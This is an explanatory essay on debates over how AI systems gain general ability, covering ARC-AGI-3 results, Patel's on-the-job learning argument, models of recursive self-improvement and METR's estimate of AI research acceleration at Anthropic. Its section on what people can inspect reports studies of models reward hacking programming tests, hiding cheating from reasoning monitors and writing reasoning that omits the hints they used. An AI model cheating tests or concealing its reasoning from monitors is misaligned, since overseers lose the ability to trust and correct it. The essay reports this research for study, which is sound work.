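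Claude Opus 5's results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, are a reason for caution about the model. According to The Decoder, its lead over the previous version was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on similar games would produce this pattern, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model that the company could have prepared with ARC-AGI-3's format in mind, and the same doubt applies to Astra.

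Research, unlike a game, has no hidden goal that a designer put there for the player to find. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Two case studies are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work, and the paper predates Astra, so its findings may not hold for the newest agents.

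Still, METR's staff were no more impressed by the AI tests that models designed for them. An amplification theorist would expect this if judging research is a skill people learn over years from supervisors and referees, since little of that feedback gets written down. On the distinct-capacity view, the agents lacked a general ability to see what matters. Two rejected projects are too few to decide between these explanations. If agents improve once developers train them on thousands of referees' reports, the first will become more plausible.

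### The macrophage on the slide

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks the need to keep training AIs on skills in advance shows that something is missing. AI companies pay for simulated workplaces in which AIs practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if AIs will soon be able to learn on the job, and that general AI is not close if they won't.

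Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a standard problem and it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses the point, because the lab prepares its slides in its own way, the next small task will be different again, and it is impractical to build a training programme for each one. A human assistant learns such tasks from a few explanations and corrections.

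Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares current training to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs for which specialists wrote down their knowledge as rules. Companies now pay doctors and scientists to write questions and example answers. Millidge infers that today's models lack "the critical core of learning" that a general AI would need. *Large language models are general but not that general* similarly observes that models trained on the whole public web still have trouble using simple websites reliably.

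Patel considers two objections. The first is that companies are training these skills to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how models can learn on the job. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades, and he adds that an AI researcher wouldn't need some of these skills, such as making PowerPoint slides. The second is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but not for skills specific to one company or lab.

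Companies' actions are weak evidence of what they expect, though. A company confident of having a good learner in three years would still want to sell something useful in the meantime, and customers want help with Excel now. The macrophage example is also untested, because nobody in the story showed a model labelled slides and the biologist's explanations. The example is useful mainly because it describes precisely what a model would have to do, which is learn a local skill from a few corrections and keep it.

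### Notes and collectives

A commenter under Patel's essay suggests two ways for AI systems to learn on the job without a human-like core. The first uses context, the text a model is currently processing. If developers train a model in enough different environments, it might learn to enter a new situation, work out what is going on and keep notes for itself. The notes would serve as long-term memory, so the model's weights wouldn't have to change.

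This was speculation when the commenter wrote it. Astra's games are now evidence that the idea can work on a small scale, since Astra learned each game entirely from context and needed less experience than people did. The difference between its two harnesses shows how much depends on what the system keeps.

A model can also use notes from another model. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, gave notes from GPT-5.6 to a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The smaller model's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games rose from 37.33 to 96.42, and it wrote a third as much, though Agno was testing its own product. If the notes described the same games, the smaller model learned them as a child learns to prepare manioc, by following someone who already knew how. That is useful at work, but it doesn't show that the smaller model got better at learning.

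Notes can be wrong, and a worker who writes down a wrong guess about macrophages and trusts it for months is worse off than one who forgot it. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that rates its confidence in every note from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something it has confirmed repeatedly. It revises its notes at regular intervals and whenever it loses a game or reaches a new level. At work, the signal to revise may be much weaker, because mislabelling a cell doesn't produce an obvious failure like losing a game.

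Second, the commenter suggests considering a company's worth of agents instead of one. Suppose AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a skill. Tens of thousands of copies could gather that experience at once, notice which skills they lacked, build the training environments and update the model they all share. If a person needs a year to learn the job, 10,000 copies would collect a thousand years of experience in about five weeks. The commenter admits that this fails for skills such as winning a war, because the copies can't fight a thousand wars.

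Pooling experience fails for the macrophages too. Suppose a new assistant needs 50 slides to learn how this lab's macrophages look, and the lab makes 50 slides a week. A collective that needed a thousand times as many slides would have to wait 19 years, however many copies it had. Pooling works when many people do the same job, but Patel's argument is about what differs between workplaces.

The reply therefore depends on the first suggestion for local skills and the second for common ones, which makes it an amplification account of learning at work. The collective's procedure resembles Drexler's development services and would produce broad competence even if each copy learned slowly. Patel himself describes a future in which agents do different jobs and send what they learn back to a shared model. He expects progress on this to be gradual, and human-level learning at work to take another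 five to ten years. The commenter thinks automated AI research could shorten that wait considerably.

### How little experience is enough?

Some systems do change their weights as they learn. In test-time training, a system briefly trains on a puzzle's own examples, often with rotated or recoloured copies, before it answers. In 2024 this method raised the best competition score on the original ARC puzzles to 53.5 per cent. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with the same technique and a small model, but scored only 24 per cent, even though the model had practised on many artificial puzzles beforehand. With this method a system learns from a handful of examples, which is what Patel asks for. But it starts afresh with each puzzle, so the results don't show that a system can keep learning for months without losing older skills.

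How efficient a learner looks depends on when you start counting its experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts from the first move of a new game, and by that measure Astra is more efficient than most people. If the count included training, people would be far more efficient. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on about as much text as a child encounters, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts this earlier experience against a system, but an employer choosing between a model and a new human assistant would not care about it.

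Board games show the same contrast. AlphaZero learned chess from about 44 million games against itself. Someone who played five games a day would need 24,000 years to play as many. A person who plays a thousand games improves far more than AlphaZero did in its first thousand. This is weaker evidence for a distinct capacity than it looks, because developers had little reason to make AlphaZero learn from fewer games when it could easily play more against itself. Its network was also tiny compared with a brain, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger language models need less text to reach the same level of performance. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if companies tried as hard to make systems learn from less experience as they have to raise scores.

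People benefit from earlier experience too. An assistant who learns to recognise macrophages in a week has decades of experience behind them, like Byrnes's restaurant owner, so an amplification theorist can treat that week as the last small step in a very long training. But this doesn't explain why a model with far more training than the assistant would still need a special programme for the last step, if Patel is right that it would. One could test this by giving a current model and a new assistant the same fifty slides and the same corrections, then comparing their mistakes on the next fifty, and again six months later, when the lab has changed its stain.

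## What each view implies for current AI systems

If ability comes mainly from skills, methods and iteration, AI should improve gradually as developers add skills, better tools and longer runs. If ability requires a capacity that current models lack, those additions should help less and less until somebody finds the missing part, and then progress should jump. On the specialisation view, AI will beat people at more and more tasks, but there will be no moment when it becomes general.

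### An argument from 2008

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had an early version of this argument in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into how minds work could matter more than any amount of accumulated detail. His main evidence was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He expected that an AI able to redesign itself would go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, and that this would happen inside a single project.

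Hanson thought that ability consists mostly of content, meaning many separate pieces of knowledge and technique. Most innovations are small, and rivals can buy or copy them, so he doubted that one project could outgrow everyone else. He still thought overall progress could be fast. In an article that year, he noted that farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster than before, and he suggested that machine intelligence might make the economy double every few weeks instead of every fifteen years or so.

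Hanson and Yudkowsky were each only partly right about language models. The models learned from an enormous amount of content, as Hanson would have expected, but one fairly simple design learned nearly all of it, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. So far no company has gained a large lead over the others. Patel observes that several supposed advantages, such as having more users to learn from, have barely reduced competition between the leading laboratories.

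A missing capacity could also arrive gradually. Patel compares learning on the job with learning from examples in a prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a language model could learn from such examples, but developers are still improving that ability. If the missing capacity develops the same way, there may be no sudden jump in what AI systems can do.

### When improvements feed on themselves

Progress could also be very fast without any new capacity. A model that has only skills and methods can still write code for the next model, invent training problems and run experiments. If the next model is better at this work, development may speed up.

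Suppose a 1 per cent improvement leads to another 0.5 per cent in the next round of development, then 0.25 per cent, and so on. The total is 2 per cent. If each gain leads to another nine-tenths as large, the total is 10 per cent. If each gain leads to a larger one, the gains keep growing until something limits them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar ratio, comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The ratio can pass 1 at any level of ability, because it depends on how the research process works. A very productive laboratory can make rapid progress while the ratio is below 1.

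Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI has reached that point. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Their condition for an acceleration that sustains itself, without more staff or computers, is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

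The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the term is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term is how much research effort rises with each point, and it has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

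Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that is accurate and AI gave them no help at the start, their productivity rose by only about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger. Two of them, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

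An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive kinds of computation, and AI can improve only one. Making that one ten times cheaper cuts the total cost to 55 per cent of the original. Making it free would cut the total to 50 per cent, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

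They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at AI research, programming and mathematics but not at messier work. The specialisation view would predict something like this. But a narrow system might discover a better learning algorithm while trying to raise its benchmark scores, and that could make later systems broader.

### Is AI research speeding up?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI research that speeds itself up. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting it requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and that automation be a plausible cause.

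In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the claim was worded with less certainty in a private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

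Five days later Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's August statement is therefore out of date, but the filing is partly a forecast.

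The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased Anthropic models.

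METR is confident that the speed-up in Anthropic's development didn't come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check either claim.

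Cotra argues that for progress to double, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. If better algorithms and more computing power used to contribute equally to progress, and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling the pace with the same number of experiments takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra suggests roughly ten times, after allowing for a smaller effect and for good ideas becoming harder to find.

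That is close to the factor of twelve that Anthropic's staff reported for the company's best internal model, but the agreement is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and framing. It also warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

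The amount of code that staff produce is also a poor guide. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A reader of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa points out that a company can use extra code to test more ideas without finding good ones more often. If AI can't speed up half of the work in a project, making the other half instant only doubles the pace.

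In Cunningham's model, a factor of twelve over 16 points would be almost exactly at the threshold. But Anthropic's internal models are newer than Opus 4.8 and probably further up the scale, which would reduce the gain per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort. So progress may well have doubled without being able to keep accelerating by itself.

These findings count against the idea that current methods have reached a plateau. They don't show that a general capacity is unnecessary, because people still direct the work. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Researchers may be supplying the judgement that models lack, though models show some sign of acquiring it. Cunningham and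 colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

McCandlish also says that Anthropic withheld what is driving the speed-up because it is commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. We would need that information to tell whether the speed-up comes from many small improvements or one important discovery.

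### What a score describes

If ability depends on method, a model's score can rise without retraining when it gets a better harness or a larger budget, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on ARC-AGI-3. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release therefore learns only what the model can do with the harnesses and budgets available at the time. If customers later build a better harness, the result may no longer hold.

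METR has tried to include the budget in the measurement. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. By that estimate, $10,000 of human work would gain about 4 per cent, so a model's score can be compared with what people achieve for the same money.

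Budgets can change quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. A test with a budget of a few dollars would be weak evidence of what such a researcher can get from the same model.

The model still matters a great deal, since GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness. A supporter of the distinct-capacity view could say that harnesses only reveal or hide abilities the model already has, so evaluators should look for abilities that no harness or training example could have supplied. One possible test is to remove a whole scientific field from the training data, give the model the problems that led people to create the field, and see whether the model reinvents it. This would be very informative, but it would require training a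 large model from scratch, and traces of the field would probably survive in textbooks on other subjects.

An evaluation's result can depend on what it covers, as Anthropic's November documents show. The company's filing says its research as a whole has met the threshold. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on that model's abilities and risks, says the model itself has not, though the company is uncertain about this. Both can be true because the research depends on people, computers and several models working together.

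### What people can inspect

The amplification view is somewhat reassuring about safety. If an AI system does hard things through long chains of small steps, much of its work should appear in its notes, programs and tool calls, where people can read it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught the cheating much more often when it could read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions.

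But written reasoning is not always a faithful record. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Also in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time.

The amplification view gives a reason to expect less visible reasoning. As a model learns to do more in a single step, it needs to write fewer steps, just as a pupil who has done enough long multiplication stops writing down what to carry. Astra can already do some fairly long tasks without writing any reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning it does write has become harder to monitor. Faster output makes monitoring harder still, because researchers who get ten times as much work from AI can't read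 ten times as much.

On the distinct-capacity view, the important change could happen inside the network as training adjusts its billions of numbers. Training could produce a general ability without anyone understanding it. The first sign might be that the model can suddenly handle problems unlike any in its training.

However, a new capacity would probably be weak at first. It should also raise scores on many unrelated tasks at once, so developers who test models during training would have a good chance of noticing it, and outsiders much less. METR's assessment covered three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026, none of which the public could test. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning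 threshold. The public can therefore get little warning of new abilities, whether they come from a new capacity or from many small improvements.

### Two forecasts

In early 2025 Harth estimated, in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, that the best reasoning models could manage about four steps in which each depends on the last. He thought AI would have to outdo what a smart person can work out in ten years, which takes a very large number of steps. He guessed that general AI was more than ten years away, perhaps fifteen, even if progress continued smoothly. He said his numbers were guesses, and he allowed that models might instead go from four steps to 1,000 in two years if sequential reasoning turned out to be "a single trick".

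On one kind of task, that jump came within months. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, carried out more than a thousand dependent steps in a test by Sinha and colleagues. To complete four steps half the time, a model must get each one right 84 per cent of the time. To complete a thousand, it needs 99.93 per cent, an error rate about 230 times lower. But the researchers gave the model the plan, and Harth thought that working out how to divide up a task is usually the hardest part, so the result doesn't refute him.

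Astra's results are more of a problem for Harth's forecast, because Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and divided up the work itself. But those games give frequent feedback, whereas Harth was most doubtful about steps that are hard to check, such as inventing a useful concept. He also suggested, without much confidence, that people and AI might work better together than alone, since models were good at short pieces of reasoning and people at long ones. METR's finding that Anthropic's speed-up comes largely from researchers using AI as an assistant fits that suggestion well. Harth's main forecast runs to 2035, so it's too early to judge, but models have already done more than his scale led readers to expect.

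In December 2025, Patel forecast that human-level learning on the job would take another five to ten years. He expected laboratories to release early versions in 2026 and then copy one another's improvements, with none of them getting far ahead. He thought that by 2030 models would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year but would not have automated all office work.

Astra learned the ARC games in fewer actions than people needed, which is faster progress than Patel's argument suggested. But each game is short, and he was asking for a worker that keeps learning for months. He had also cited Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much compute to produce a gain like the one between successive GPT models. If METR is right, Anthropic's models have since improved faster without faster growth in training compute, so that estimate now looks like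 a poor guide to overall progress.

The commenter who answered Patel expected automated research to shorten the wait. If everything relevant to continual learning advanced twice as fast as before, a wait of five to ten years would become two and a half to five. We can't yet tell whether it will, because METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks and no published measurement shows whether progress on continual learning is speeding up at the same rate. Anthropic's results show that a system without a child's ability to learn can speed up a great deal of AI research. Patel doubted that such a system could discover how to build one with that ability, and the results don't show that it can.
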